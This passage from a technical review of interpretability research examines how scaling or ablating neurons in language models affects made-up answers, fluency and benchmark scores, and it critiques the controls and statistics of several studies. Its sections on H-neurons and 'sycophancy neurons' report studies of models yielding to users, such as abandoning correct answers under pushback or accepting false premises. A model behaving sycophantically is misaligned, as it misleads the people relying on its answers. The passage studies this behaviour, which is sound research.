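A random set of neurons matched only by layer and count may disturb the model much less than a set chosen for its activity, because scaling a nearly inactive neuron does almost nothing. One can reduce this difference by drawing random neurons whose average contribution, |z_j|·‖w_j‖, is similar to that of the selected ones. *DV-Lens* (2026) uses a comparable control for edits to the columns of weight matrices. It rescales each random edit to the size of the real one and discards pairs that differ by more than 2.5%. The real edits succeeded in 30.82% of cases on average and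 the random ones in 3.13%. *DV-Lens* notes that this comparison does not measure how much random edits vary, because each real edit had only one random counterpart.

The effect of editing randomly chosen neurons can vary a great deal from one draw to the next. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) set random outputs of W_up to zero, which also sets the corresponding neurons to zero. For 1,000 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity over 100 draws averaged 112.8, with a standard deviation of 191.4, compared with 17.9 for the unedited model. A standard deviation larger than the average means that a few draws did far more damage than most. If a selected set is compared with only one random draw, almost any set can look special or ordinary, depending on the draw.

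The number of random sets also limits the strength of the conclusion. With five random sets, the selected set will have the largest effect by chance one time in six. It takes 19 to reduce that chance to 5%.

Even if editing the selected units has a much larger effect than editing random units, the test is not passed if the random edits also have a large effect. *Prune to Probe* (2026) rejects every case in which random edits change the output by more than a set limit, even when editing the selected units changes it much more. In these cases the model is sensitive to disturbance in general, so one cannot attribute the effect to a specific mechanism.

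A stricter control would scale neurons whose activity correlates strongly with that of the selected neurons, instead of random ones. Cavus and colleagues propose this test but did not run it. For each selected neuron, one could choose an unselected neuron in the same layer that has a correlation above 0.7 with it, and scale that partner by the same factor. The partners are active at roughly the same tokens as the selected neurons, so scaling them would disturb the model at those tokens, which a random edit usually does not do. If scaling the partners worked equally well, the selected neurons would be interchangeable with others in a larger group. If it had no effect, that would be much better evidence that the selected neurons are responsible for the intended change than a comparison with random neurons provides.

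### Random suppression in the legal-reasoning study

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* addresses the concern that any modest disturbance might change benchmark scores. As a control for setting the top 0.5% of neurons for each task to zero, the researchers did the same to an equal number of randomly drawn neurons. With seven models and seven tasks, this gives 49 comparisons, of which the following are a selection (scores in %):

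| Model and task | Unedited | Selected neurons at 0 | Random neurons at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, US law | 70.8 | 0.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese law | 64.5 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Swiss law | 14.2 | 1.4 | 43.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Swiss law | 39.8 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese law | 25.0 | 0.0 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 66.9 | 0.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, physical common sense | 11.2 | 23.1 | 38.9 |

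In all 49 comparisons, zeroing the selected neurons gave a lower score than zeroing the random ones, usually by a wide margin. So the selected neurons matter more than average ones, and a random disturbance of this size does not reproduce the collapse.

The paper also describes the scores under random suppression as almost identical to the baseline, but its results do not support this. Random suppression moved the score by at least 10 points in 20 of the 49 comparisons, upwards in 13 and downwards in 7. Qwen3-14B was the only model in which all seven scores stayed within 8 points of the baseline. In Qwen3-8B, suppressing random neurons raised the score on Swiss law by 29 points. Someone who saw the same rise after suppressing a chosen set of neurons would probably report a success.

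Some of the gains probably come from changes in answer format. On the two-option common-sense questions, the unedited GPT-OSS-20B scored only 11.2% and the unedited Gemma 4 E4B 0.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Apparently, many of their answers were not in a form that the scorer accepted. An edit that changes the format can raise the score without improving the model's knowledge or reasoning, so a benchmark on which the unedited model scores well below chance is unsuitable for testing an edit.

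The random control neurons were also not matched to the selected ones by layer or type. The study counts attention query and key outputs as neurons, and in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B the selected neurons were concentrated among them. A uniform random draw mostly picks feed-forward units because those blocks are much wider. In these two models, the comparison therefore cannot show whether the collapse came from disabling the particular units selected or would follow from disabling any equally large set of query and key units.

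### Amplification and several strengths

If the selected units produce made-up answers, amplifying them should increase the number of such answers. A factor of 1.5 pairs naturally with 0.5, and 2 with 0, because the factors in each pair change activations by the same amount in opposite directions. Testing both directions detects edits that work only by disturbing the model. If accuracy falls in both directions, as it did slightly when Cavus and colleagues scaled H-neurons, general disturbance is a plausible explanation.

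The check can fail even when the units matter. A model that already makes up nearly every answer has little room to get worse, and a word's probability can peak near the original activation, so raising or lowering the activation reduces it. Passing the check is also inconclusive. A neuron that makes the model attempt an answer instead of refusing will pass, because suppressing it produces more refusals and therefore fewer made-up answers.

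Testing several scaling factors guards against a lucky result at one of them. The effect should be small near a factor of 1 and usually grow as the factor moves away from it. But each additional factor adds another chance of a false positive, so someone who tests four should require a p-value below 0.05/4 or choose one factor in advance.

### Held-out prompts and other tasks

An edit may work only on the prompts used to find it. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of how to test for this. When Google's Gemma 4 models have to write a long list, such as all 88 constellations, they often repeat one entry until they run out of space. The researchers changed a small fraction of the units in each of four models. They set three neurons to zero in the E4B model and 1,062 in the 31B model. In the 26B model they disabled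 three experts, which are separate feed-forward networks that the model chooses between for each token. In E2B, the smallest model, they reversed the sign of one neuron and amplified another, so that edit was not suppression.

They then made no further changes to the edits and tested them with new random seeds on four paraphrased prompts and two new ones. The number of looping answers fell from 46 of 384 to 12 of 384, mainly because of the E4B and 31B models. They also ran five random edits per model, which matched the selected edit in layer, number of units and type of change. The comparison supported the selected edit in E4B but not in the 26B model. It clearly supported the E2B edit only without visible reasoning, and the 31B edit only with it. Without this control, the drop in loops would have looked like equally good evidence for all four edits.

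The same study shows why the test should use whole answers. In E2B, removing blocks in layers 13 to 15 had the strongest effect on the probability of the next repeated token, but the edits that best prevented loops were in layers 10 and 12. A unit can strongly affect the next word of a loop that has already begun but have little influence on whether the loop starts.

One should also run the edit on a task that it is supposed to leave alone. The legal study set the neurons selected for one task to zero and tested the model on the other six. In Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, the damage was mostly confined to the task used for selection. In both Qwen3 models, scores on nearly every task fell close to zero, which showed that the selected neurons were important for almost all the tasks. The random control had shown only that the selected neurons were important. Judged by that control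 alone, Qwen3-14B seemed to offer the best evidence for neurons specific to law, because its control was the cleanest of all seven models.

### Fluency and general ability

Perplexity on ordinary text needs checking even when the edit covers only a few units. Qin and colleagues searched for the smallest set of units whose removal destroys a model's ability to produce language. They added random noise to the input vectors of a short Wikipedia text, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and set them to zero one by one until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

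Removing between 3 and 45 units was enough to severely degrade each of 21 models, which had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Gemma, DeepSeek-R1, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 families. In 18 of them, 13 or fewer units were enough. In Qwen2.5-72B, removing three units raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.2 to about 22,400. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing 45 raised it from 7.4 to 101. Three models of about 70 billion parameters scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks after the edit.

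Units that look harmless when tested separately can break a model when scaled down together. Llama-3.2-1B starts at a perplexity of 17.9. Its perplexity was at most 18.5 after removing any one of the four critical units and at most 24.9 after removing any three, but about 1.6 million after removing all four.

The damage also depends very unevenly on the scaling factor. Qin and colleagues scaled the critical units in two large models and measured perplexity on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text:

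| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B, 7 units | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

Scaling the selected units by 0.8 is harmless. At 0.5, the Llama model is only slightly worse, but at 0.3 it no longer produces usable language. Reversing the units' sign does much less damage than removing them, which suggests that later layers depend more on the units having a large magnitude than on their sign. Qin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

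Most of these critical units may be entries of the vector that the block adds to the residual stream, and they are probably not neurons in the sense used here. The study counts more than 1.1 billion units in the 72-billion-parameter model, while Qwen2.5-32B has about 1.8 million feed-forward neurons. It also places most critical units in the down-projection and lists them separately from the outputs of W_gate and W_up.

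Removing even a few ordinary neurons can do considerable harm. When Qin and colleagues removed the ten highest-ranked outputs of W_gate and W_up, perplexity rose from 17.9 to 73.6 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 18.2 to 40.3 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Removing ten random outputs of W_up from the Llama model raised its perplexity by only 0.002 on average. An edit is therefore not shown to be safe just because it changes fewer than 0.1% of neurons. The critical units stayed the same in several other versions of the same models, so one could locate them once per model family and exclude them from every later edit.

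Perplexity can miss a loss of knowledge or reasoning, so the edited model also needs testing on general benchmarks. Lazaridis and colleagues used five, covering instruction following, truthfulness, science questions and mathematics, and found no statistically detectable losses. Such a result is more reassuring when the benchmarks contain more questions. If the edit switches the model's answers between right and wrong on 8% of 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy extends about 1.8 percentage points to either side, so an observed change of zero is compatible with a real loss of 1.7 points. The interval should therefore exclude any loss larger than the one chosen as acceptable. Cavus and colleagues did not test general ability and acknowledge that its loss could explain the effects they measured.

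### Reading the outputs

A scorer can count a failure as a success, most commonly when the model refuses to answer. Suppose a model gives 700 correct and 300 made-up answers to 1,000 questions, and after the edit it gives 650 correct answers, 280 made-up ones and 70 refusals. The rate of made-up answers has fallen by 2 percentage points, but the model now answers 50 fewer questions correctly. Reporting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately shows both changes.

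An automated scorer can easily miss broken text that a reader would notice. After Qin and colleagues removed the critical units, Llama-3.3-70B answered "What is the capital of France?" with a row of backslashes. A program that counts false statements would find none in that answer. A benchmark score of zero is also ambiguous. In the programming test, Qin and colleagues counted the answers that contained anything that looked like code, so a zero means that the model had stopped writing code at all.

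Chen and colleagues counted how many outputs were valid JSON, the format in which the model had to list its references. The share was 100% both without the edit and with suppression, 99% with amplification, and 97% with random neurons suppressed. This rules out a broken format as the cause of the change in correct authors, but valid JSON can still contain wrong titles.

The scorer also needs to be checked. Lazaridis and colleagues had people judge 81 outputs without seeing the results of their automatic loop detector. About 88% of the outputs the detector flagged were real loops, and it found about 82% of all the loops in the sample. They also recorded whether each answer ended naturally, how many list entries were unique, and, for one prompt, how many of the 50 US states it contained. An edit that reduced loops merely by cutting the lists short would have failed these measures.

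Even so, some failures changed form. When the researchers allowed longer answers, the two larger models stopped repeating single entries but spent thousands of tokens correcting themselves about facts they could not recall. The detector was not built to find this kind of failure. The test's settings can also hide what the model does. The researchers left out MMLU because its limit on answer length cut off replies that began with an explanation, so the score would have depended on how soon the model gave its answer.

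If a failure affects 3% of outputs, reading 100 randomly chosen ones gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It is best to mix edited and unedited outputs without labels, because a reader who expects an improvement may overlook a new kind of mistake.

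## Do neurons that predict made-up answers also control them?

A probe can find neurons whose activity correlates with made-up answers. Between December 2025 and September 2026, five studies changed the activations of such neurons to see whether the answers changed too. Gao and colleagues report that scaling these neurons, called H-neurons, changes how readily a model goes along with its user. The four later studies measured whether factual answers became more accurate. Their effects were close to zero, too uncertain to interpret, or in the wrong direction.

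Later papers have also described the first paper's findings imprecisely. Chen and colleagues write that suppressing H-neurons reduced errors on factual questions, but Gao and colleagues report no such result.

### H-neurons and compliance

H-neurons predict made-up answers moderately well. In the six models Gao and colleagues tested, classifiers that used these neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time on TriviaQA, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. Guessing would give 50%. On questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine, the H-neuron classifiers were right 72% to 97% of the time in five of the models, but only 43% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B.

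The researchers suspected that these neurons do something more general than produce errors. A model that invents an answer gives users what they asked for at the expense of truth. Gao's team call this over-compliance. If H-neurons drive it, scaling them should also change other tasks in which a model can give in to the user. The team multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured a compliance rate on four benchmarks. One covers harmful requests, and the other three work as follows:

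- FalseQA asks questions with a false premise, for example about the feathers of cats. The model complies if it answers without correcting the premise.
- FaithEval supplies a text with a false claim and asks about it. The model complies if it picks the answer that the text supports.
- In the sycophancy test, the user objects to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model complies if it switches to a wrong answer.

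Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four. The average slope was about 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. Since compliance is a percentage, a slope of 3.03 presumably means that removing the neurons lowers compliance by about three percentage points and tripling their activations raises it by about six. Gao and colleagues attribute the lower slope to greater robustness in larger models. But the edit was also smaller in those models, because H-neurons made up a smaller share of them on average.

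Some curves did not rise steadily. On FalseQA and the harmful requests, compliance in some models dipped at intermediate factors. In Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, sycophancy rose and then fell as the factor increased. The researchers suggest that strong amplification pushes the model's internal values outside their normal range.

Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a baseline for their classifiers, but do not report scaling random neurons as a control. A model damaged by any edit might miss a false premise or abandon a correct answer, so general damage could raise compliance on two of the tests. Damage is a less likely explanation for the FaithEval result, because it should make it harder for the model to find the answer that the text supports.

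Compliance is sometimes the right behavior. FaithEval counts the answer from the text as correct, because a model working with a supplied document is supposed to follow it. An edit that lowers this score may make the model worse at such work. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simple suppression or amplification is not enough for effective control, and that reducing made-up answers has to be balanced against helpfulness.

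### Factual accuracy

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi directly tested factual and other errors in Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 200 held-out questions in each of six domains. They selected each domain's neurons with a probe trained on that domain, then multiplied the neurons' activations by 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 or 3.

Setting the neurons to zero raised the error rate by 0.0019 on average (p = 0.316), a net increase of about seven errors across 3,600 answers. Tripling their activations lowered the error rate by 0.0006. Scaling random neurons had almost no effect at any factor.

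This null result is fairly precise. If the test compared the 18 combinations of model and domain, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +0.6 percentage points, which would exclude any average reduction in errors large enough to be useful.

However, the result is weaker evidence about made-up facts than its precision suggests. Only the TriviaQA questions are open-ended. In the other five domains the model picks from fixed choices, so it can be wrong without inventing anything, and an edit changes the answer only if two options were nearly tied. TriviaQA contributed 600 of the 3,600 answers, so an effect of about a percentage point there might not show up in the average.

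Cavus and colleagues tested two 4-billion-parameter Google models on open-ended questions. They scaled the models' H-neurons by 0 and 2, using 500 questions per condition and five random seeds, and compared the results with those for random neurons from the same layers. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model and questions | Neurons | Set to 0 | Unedited | Doubled | Random neurons |
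|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 9 | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 7 | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Suppression made the answers slightly worse in both models. McNemar's test, which counts only the answers that changed between right and wrong, gave p < 0.001 for Gemma and p = 0.026 for MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues conclude that H-neurons have a larger causal effect than random neurons, and that this confirms the original claim of control.

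The results support a weaker conclusion. If the neurons caused errors, removing them should raise accuracy, but accuracy fell. In Gemma, it fell by 2.4 points when the selected neurons were removed and by 1.4 when random neurons were removed. In MedGemma, removing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the drop from removing the selected ones. The claim depends on the comparison with random neurons, but the paper reports p-values only for the comparison with the unedited model.

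The p-values may also be too small. Accuracy varied between seeds by only 0.3 to 0.9 points, whereas five separate samples of 500 questions would typically differ by about 2.2 points. The five runs therefore probably used the same 500 questions. If the test treated all 2,500 answers as independent, it overstated the evidence.

### Medical questions

Vankadaru and colleagues studied three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of medical questions. Their probes predicted wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.86. They then tried to change the answers by steering activations in the layer where detection worked best. Their steering did not multiply activations by a factor, so the results are only indirect evidence about suppression.

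The researchers tried three targets for the edit: the neurons with the highest CETT, the main direction in which activations vary, and the difference between average activations on wrong and correct answers. They measured the effect on the 20% of questions they had held out.

Editing the selected neurons moved the model's output by 0.012 on average, and editing random neurons moved it by 0.008. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096, so editing the selected neurons may have a slightly larger effect, by at most about one percentage point. Stronger steering did not make correct answers more or less likely. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant difference.

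Some of the 16 tests had little chance of detecting an effect. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave only 89 wrong answers out of 4,992, which leaves about 18 in the held-out fifth. Vankadaru and colleagues point this out and rely mainly on the datasets with more errors.

The detection scores pool four datasets on which the models fail at very different rates. Meditron-7B, for example, got 74% of MedQA exam questions wrong but only 5% of the questions in PubMedQA-artificial, an automatically generated set. A detector could therefore score well just by identifying which dataset a question came from. The middle column below gives the AUROC of such a detector, calculated from the published error counts.

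| Model | Probe on all questions | Knowing only the dataset | Probe within MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the probe predicts made-up answers barely better than the dataset alone does, and within MedQA it does only a little better than chance. Much of what it detects may be the type of question, and changing neurons that respond to that probably wouldn't correct the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe clearly detects more than the type of question, so the failure to control that model is more informative.

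### Citation neurons

Chen and colleagues report the most encouraging results. They scaled a separate set of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for each field of a reference. They tested ten topics and two citation styles, with five references per prompt and greedy decoding. Each row shows the accuracy of one field when they scaled that field's own neurons.

| Field | Neurons | Unedited | × 0 | × 0.5 | × 2 | × 4 | Random × 0 |
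|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3% | 82.8% | 76.5% | 73.2% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5% | 23.7% | 24.2% | 13.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 129 | 48.5% | 46.5% | 44.3% | 40.6% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2% | 35.1% | 41.1% | 38.9% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6% | 55.2% | 57.3% | 47.4% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Setting the neurons to zero raised accuracy by about six points each for titles and authors and barely changed it for DOIs. Accuracy fell by two points for years and six points for venues. On average over the five fields, it rose by one point.

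The percentages imply between 97 and 99 references in most conditions. Correct titles rose from 74 of 97 to 82 of 99, and correct author lists from 17 to 23 of 97. If the conditions are treated as separate samples, differences this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. References from the same prompt also tend to be right or wrong together, so the references from these 20 prompts provide less information than 100 independent references would.

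Chen and colleagues report p = 0.031 for the harm from amplification and p = 0.062 for the advantage of suppression over random neurons. Both tests treat each field as one observation, so with five fields the smallest possible p-value is 0.031. For the second comparison they dropped venue as a tie, which left four fields and a smallest possible value of 0.0625. The tests show that the differences have the same sign, but they don't account for how uncertain each difference is. The same method gives p ≈ 0.31 for suppression against the unedited model, a comparison the paper does not test.

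The gain in correct authors is also not specific to the author neurons. Suppressing the neurons of the other four fields raised author accuracy to between 18.8% and 23.2%. The average was 20.7%, about half of the gain from suppressing the author neurons. Multiplying the DOI neurons by 4 gave 23.7%, the same as removing the author neurons. The title gain is more specific, because most of the other suppressed sets changed titles little or made them worse. But the title gain disappears at a factor of 0.5, where title accuracy is 76.5%.

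Amplification gives the clearest pattern, with every field losing accuracy at a factor of 2 and losing more at 4. The loss for titles jumps from 3 points to 72, which looks more like a breakdown than a steady increase in errors. Accuracy also drops sharply in the other fields, reaching zero for authors, partly because a reference with an invented title is hard to match to a real publication. More importantly, Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons as a control, so multiplying any similar number of active neurons by 4 might do comparable harm.

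Removing random neurons as a control lowered the score on titles by 16.4 points. This drop is surprising because even the largest set covers only about one neuron in 8,000, and most random neurons contribute almost nothing. Chen and colleagues interpret the loss as general disruption.

A single bad draw would explain most of the drop. The figure combines five random draws. If one of them hit a critical neuron and produced no correct titles, the other four would have averaged 74.9%, close to the unedited 76.3%. The losses in the other fields are small enough to have the same explanation. The share of outputs in valid JSON fell to 97%, and one draw with 85% valid output would be enough to cause that too. The paper does not list the draws separately, so this is a guess. If it is right, a typical random edit does little harm, and the title neurons' advantage over random ones shrinks from 23 points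 to about 8.

The scaling experiment also used only ten topics, and they were fairly easy, so a gain on them may not carry over to the rest. The unedited model got 76.3% of titles right on those ten topics, compared with 45.8% on all 50 topics in the full dataset with the same number of references per prompt. Its accuracy on individual topics ranges from almost zero to over 90%.

### Which explanations fit

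The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Gao and colleagues counted how often a model gives in, while the later studies counted correct answers. An edit could make a model less willing to guess without giving it new facts, so it would refuse unfamiliar questions more often instead of making up answers.

None of the later experiments would have detected this. Cavus and colleagues score refusals as wrong, so turning a made-up answer into a refusal leaves their accuracy unchanged. In Gemma, correct answers fell from 248 to 236 per 500 questions. The 264 answers scored as wrong could all be made up, or 64 could be refusals, in which case made-up answers would have fallen by about a fifth. Most of Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks use fixed choices and the citation study uses a JSON format, so the models had little opportunity to refuse in either.

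The opposite reading also remains possible, since Gao and colleagues did not show that suppressing the H-neurons reduces made-up answers to ordinary questions. FalseQA comes close to testing this, because accepting a false premise often involves inventing details. The obvious test would use their own questions about non-existent things, which they used only for detection. One could scale the H-neurons, count made-up answers and refusals separately, and also count correct answers to ordinary questions.

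The small number of neurons is a less convincing explanation. In Gemma 3 4B, Gao and colleagues selected about 35 neurons and Cavus and colleagues only nine, which could explain a weaker benefit in the second study. But the second study's edit made the answers worse, and a weaker version of a helpful edit should still help a little. In the citation study, amplifying 224 neurons was enough to wreck the titles, yet removing them gained only six points, and removing 129 year neurons gained nothing.

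Vaddi and Vaddi favour redundancy as the explanation. They call H-neurons reliable "diagnostic markers" and suggest that the tendency to make things up is spread over many neurons, so removing a few changes little. Vankadaru and colleagues found that a probe on 500 random neurons from one layer did almost as well as their best probe. They also found that at most about three of the 50 most predictive neurons at one token position were in the top 50 at another. Cavus and colleagues found close partners for most H-neurons.

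All of this concerns how many neurons carry the signal, but neurons can carry it without influencing the answer. In the medical study, the type of question alone could produce the same pattern. If redundancy were the main obstacle, changing many neurons together should work better. Vankadaru and colleagues did this by steering along whole directions of a layer, and they still found no reliable effect. However, they edited only one layer, and later layers may have compensated. Scaling all the close partners of the H-neurons across several layers would be a better test, but none of the five studies did it.

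Differences between domains cannot explain the null results. Probes transfer poorly between domains, but the error rate hardly changed even when Vaddi and Vaddi scaled each domain's neurons on questions from that domain. Cavus and colleagues selected and tested neurons in Gemma on TriviaQA, the dataset on which Gao's team first found H-neurons.

Noise could explain the MedGemma result and most of the citation results under suppression. It is a poor explanation for the compliance results, because the trend was broadly the same across six models and four benchmarks. That trend could still reflect the disturbance caused by altering any neurons. Removing H-neurons changed compliance by perhaps three points on average, and Cavus and colleagues found that altering random neurons shifted accuracy by 1.4 and 1.8 points.

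### Why prediction does not imply control

A neuron's predictive value and its effect on the answer depend on different quantities. Suppose a model is choosing between a made-up name A and the correct name B. Ignoring later layers and the final normalisation, scaling neuron j changes the score of A minus the score of B by

(α − 1)·z_j·(w_j · (u_A − u_B))

where u_A and u_B are the stored vectors of the two names. Whether the neuron is a good predictor depends on how its activation z_j differs between wrong and correct answers. Its effect also depends on the direction of its output vector w_j, which CETT, and therefore the probe, ignores.

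Take three neurons that all have an activation of 3 when the model is about to write a wrong name and 1 when it is about to write a correct one. Each predicts errors perfectly. Their output vectors have the same length but point in different directions:

| Neuron | w_j · (u_A − u_B) | Change in A's lead over B when set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third | −0.5 | +1.5 |

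Only the first neuron is worth suppressing, because suppressing the second has no direct effect on the choice and suppressing the third makes the error more likely. A sparse probe could select any of them. If it selects all three, setting them to zero does not change A's lead.

A neuron's activity can predict made-up answers without contributing to them, for example when an unfamiliar subject causes both the activity and the error. If the model never learned the fact, suppressing neurons can at best make the model refuse to answer.

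The activity may also result from the error. Gao and colleagues average CETT over all the tokens of the answer, and Chen and colleagues over all those of a field, so if the model gets a first name wrong, the average includes activity from after the mistake. A neuron that responds to an unlikely combination of names would then be a good predictor, but scaling it down would come too late to prevent the first error. In the medical study, probes that used only activity on the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84. That signal cannot result from the wrong answer, although it may still reflect how hard the question is.

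A third possibility is that the neuron pushes towards the made-up answer, but only slightly. If the made-up answer A leads B by 4 points and the neuron supplies 0.3 of them, its activity can be a consistent sign of errors, yet removing it will almost never change the word that greedy decoding picks. The probability of the made-up answer would fall a little, but a measure that records only whether the answer is right would not detect this.

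Some units that predict made-up answers may still control them. *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, the Quebec AI institute Mila's account of its own research, describes concept activations in the middle layers that predict made-up content before the model writes anything. According to Mila, suppressing selected concepts significantly reduced such content and made answers more correct. Mila suppressed concepts rather than single neurons, so its result does not contradict the null results on H-neurons.

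Choosing neurons by their effect avoids this problem. *Perturbation Probing* identified ten "sycophancy neurons" in each model by disturbing the model's computation rather than training a probe on its activations. Despite the name, amplifying these neurons made the models less sycophantic. In Qwen3.5-2B, doubling their activations raised the share of false premises the model corrected from 52% to 88% and cut sycophantic answers from 16 to 1 out of 50. In Qwen3-4B, corrections rose from 9 to 14 on the 16 prompts used to find the neurons. These tests are small, and correcting a false premise is not the same as recalling a fact. But editing only ten neurons had an effect many times larger than the average effect of removing H-neurons.

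Researchers can combine the two approaches with little extra work. After a probe selects neurons, they can use attribution scores to find which of those neurons raise the probability of the made-up answer, and scale only those. None of the five studies did this, so their results show the effect of scaling neurons that predict errors, including any that make errors less likely.

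## Scaling down compared with ablation

To ablate a unit, researchers replace its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, then measure the model's performance. Scaling the activation by a factor α between 0 and 1 leaves a weaker copy of the original signal, so the two edits are the same only at α = 0. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes ablation as a hook that multiplies a component's output by a gate of either 0 or 1. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also allows gate values between 0 and 1, which make the unit a mixture of its own value and a replacement. When the replacement is zero, the mixture is α times the activation.

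### One neuron under each edit

The table shows what each edit does to an example neuron whose activation z averages 2 over a large sample of text. It covers one token where z is 5 and another where z is 1. The neuron's average activation is μ, and x′ is another input, drawn at random, on which its activation is 3.

| Edit | New activation | If z = 5 | If z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling with α = 0.5 | α·z | 2.5 | 0.5 |
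| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | μ | 2 | 2 |
| Resample ablation | z(x′) | 3 | 3 |
| Halfway to the mean | α·z + (1 − α)·μ | 3.5 | 1.5 |

In the last column, mean ablation raises the neuron's activation from 1 to 2. Mean ablation therefore amplifies a unit whenever its activation is below its average, even if the goal is to suppress it. Resample ablation does the same whenever the other input activates the neuron more strongly.

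*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a unit's output into its average and its deviation from that average. If the average is 2, an activation of 5 splits into 2 + 3. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the 3, which varies with the input. Scaling by 0.5 halves both parts, leaving 1 + 1.5.

Removing a direction is a broader edit, because it acts on the residual stream and not on one unit. If h is the stream's vector and d is a direction of length 1, the edit is

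h ← h − (d·h)·d

Suppose the example neuron writes along d with an output vector of length 1, and other components have already written 3 along the same direction. The stream then has a component of 8 along d. Zeroing the neuron leaves 3, but removing the direction leaves 0, because it also deletes what the other components wrote. A gentler version resets the component to its average instead of to zero:

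h ← h − (d·(h − μ_h))·d

where μ_h is the average vector of the stream. If the average component along d is 4, the edit leaves 4.

Ablating a learned feature lies between these two. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts each selected feature's whole contribution, which is the same as scaling the feature with α = 0, and leaves anything else along the same direction unchanged.

### What each edit can show

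Ablation is the right test of whether a behaviour depends on a unit. If the behaviour survives complete removal of the unit, the model can produce the behaviour without it. If the behaviour disappears, the result shows only that the model needs the unit when the alternative is to lose it entirely. *Thinking Sparks!* interprets a large drop after zeroing heads in this limited way.

Mean ablation can miss a unit that matters. For example, if a neuron's activation is 2 on every token, mean ablation leaves it unchanged, even if the neuron constantly pushes the model towards an unwanted phrase. Zeroing the neuron or scaling it down would reveal the effect. Computing the average on other text, where the neuron is less active, would also help. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

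Scaling a unit down by different amounts shows how the behaviour changes with the unit's strength. Ahmad and colleagues point out that deletions alone could not establish how self-repair works, because each one shows the behaviour at only one strength.

They also show that common ablations differ in strength from prompt to prompt. On their scale, +1 is a unit's own activation and −1 is its activation on a matched prompt with the opposite answer. If the example neuron has an activation of 5 on one prompt and 1 on its partner, a new activation v lies at (v − 3)/2 on this scale:

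| Edit on the first prompt | Activation | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +1 |
| Scaling with α = 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.25 |
| Mean ablation | 2 | −0.5 |
| Value from the partner prompt | 1 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1.5 |

Zero overshoots the value for the second answer here. If the activations were 5 and −5, zero would lie halfway between them and be a neutral choice.

The other reason to scale a unit down partially is to keep some of its useful effect. Scaling shrinks everything the unit writes by the same proportion, so partial scaling helps only when the unwanted output is easier to reverse than the useful one. Suppose a neuron adds 3 points to the lead of a made-up name in one sentence and 3 points to the lead of a correct word in another. With those points included, the name leads by 1 point and the word by 2. Removing the neuron reverses both choices. Halving its output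 takes 1.5 points from each lead and reverses only the first. If the made-up name had the larger lead, any factor that corrected it would also lose the correct word.

### Why zero can be an unnatural value

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Training fits later layers to the values that a unit normally takes. If the example neuron ranges from 1 to 6 on real text, later layers have never received a 0 from it.

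Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a unit's value can harm a model's performance. Deletion is the loss of information about the input, which ablation is meant to measure. Spoofing occurs when the new value makes the model treat the input as a different one, or conflicts with the information in other units and leaves later layers in a state that never occurred in training. An experiment that measures only the total damage includes the effect of spoofing, so it will overstate the unit's importance.

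Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with whichever constant a* does the least damage on average:

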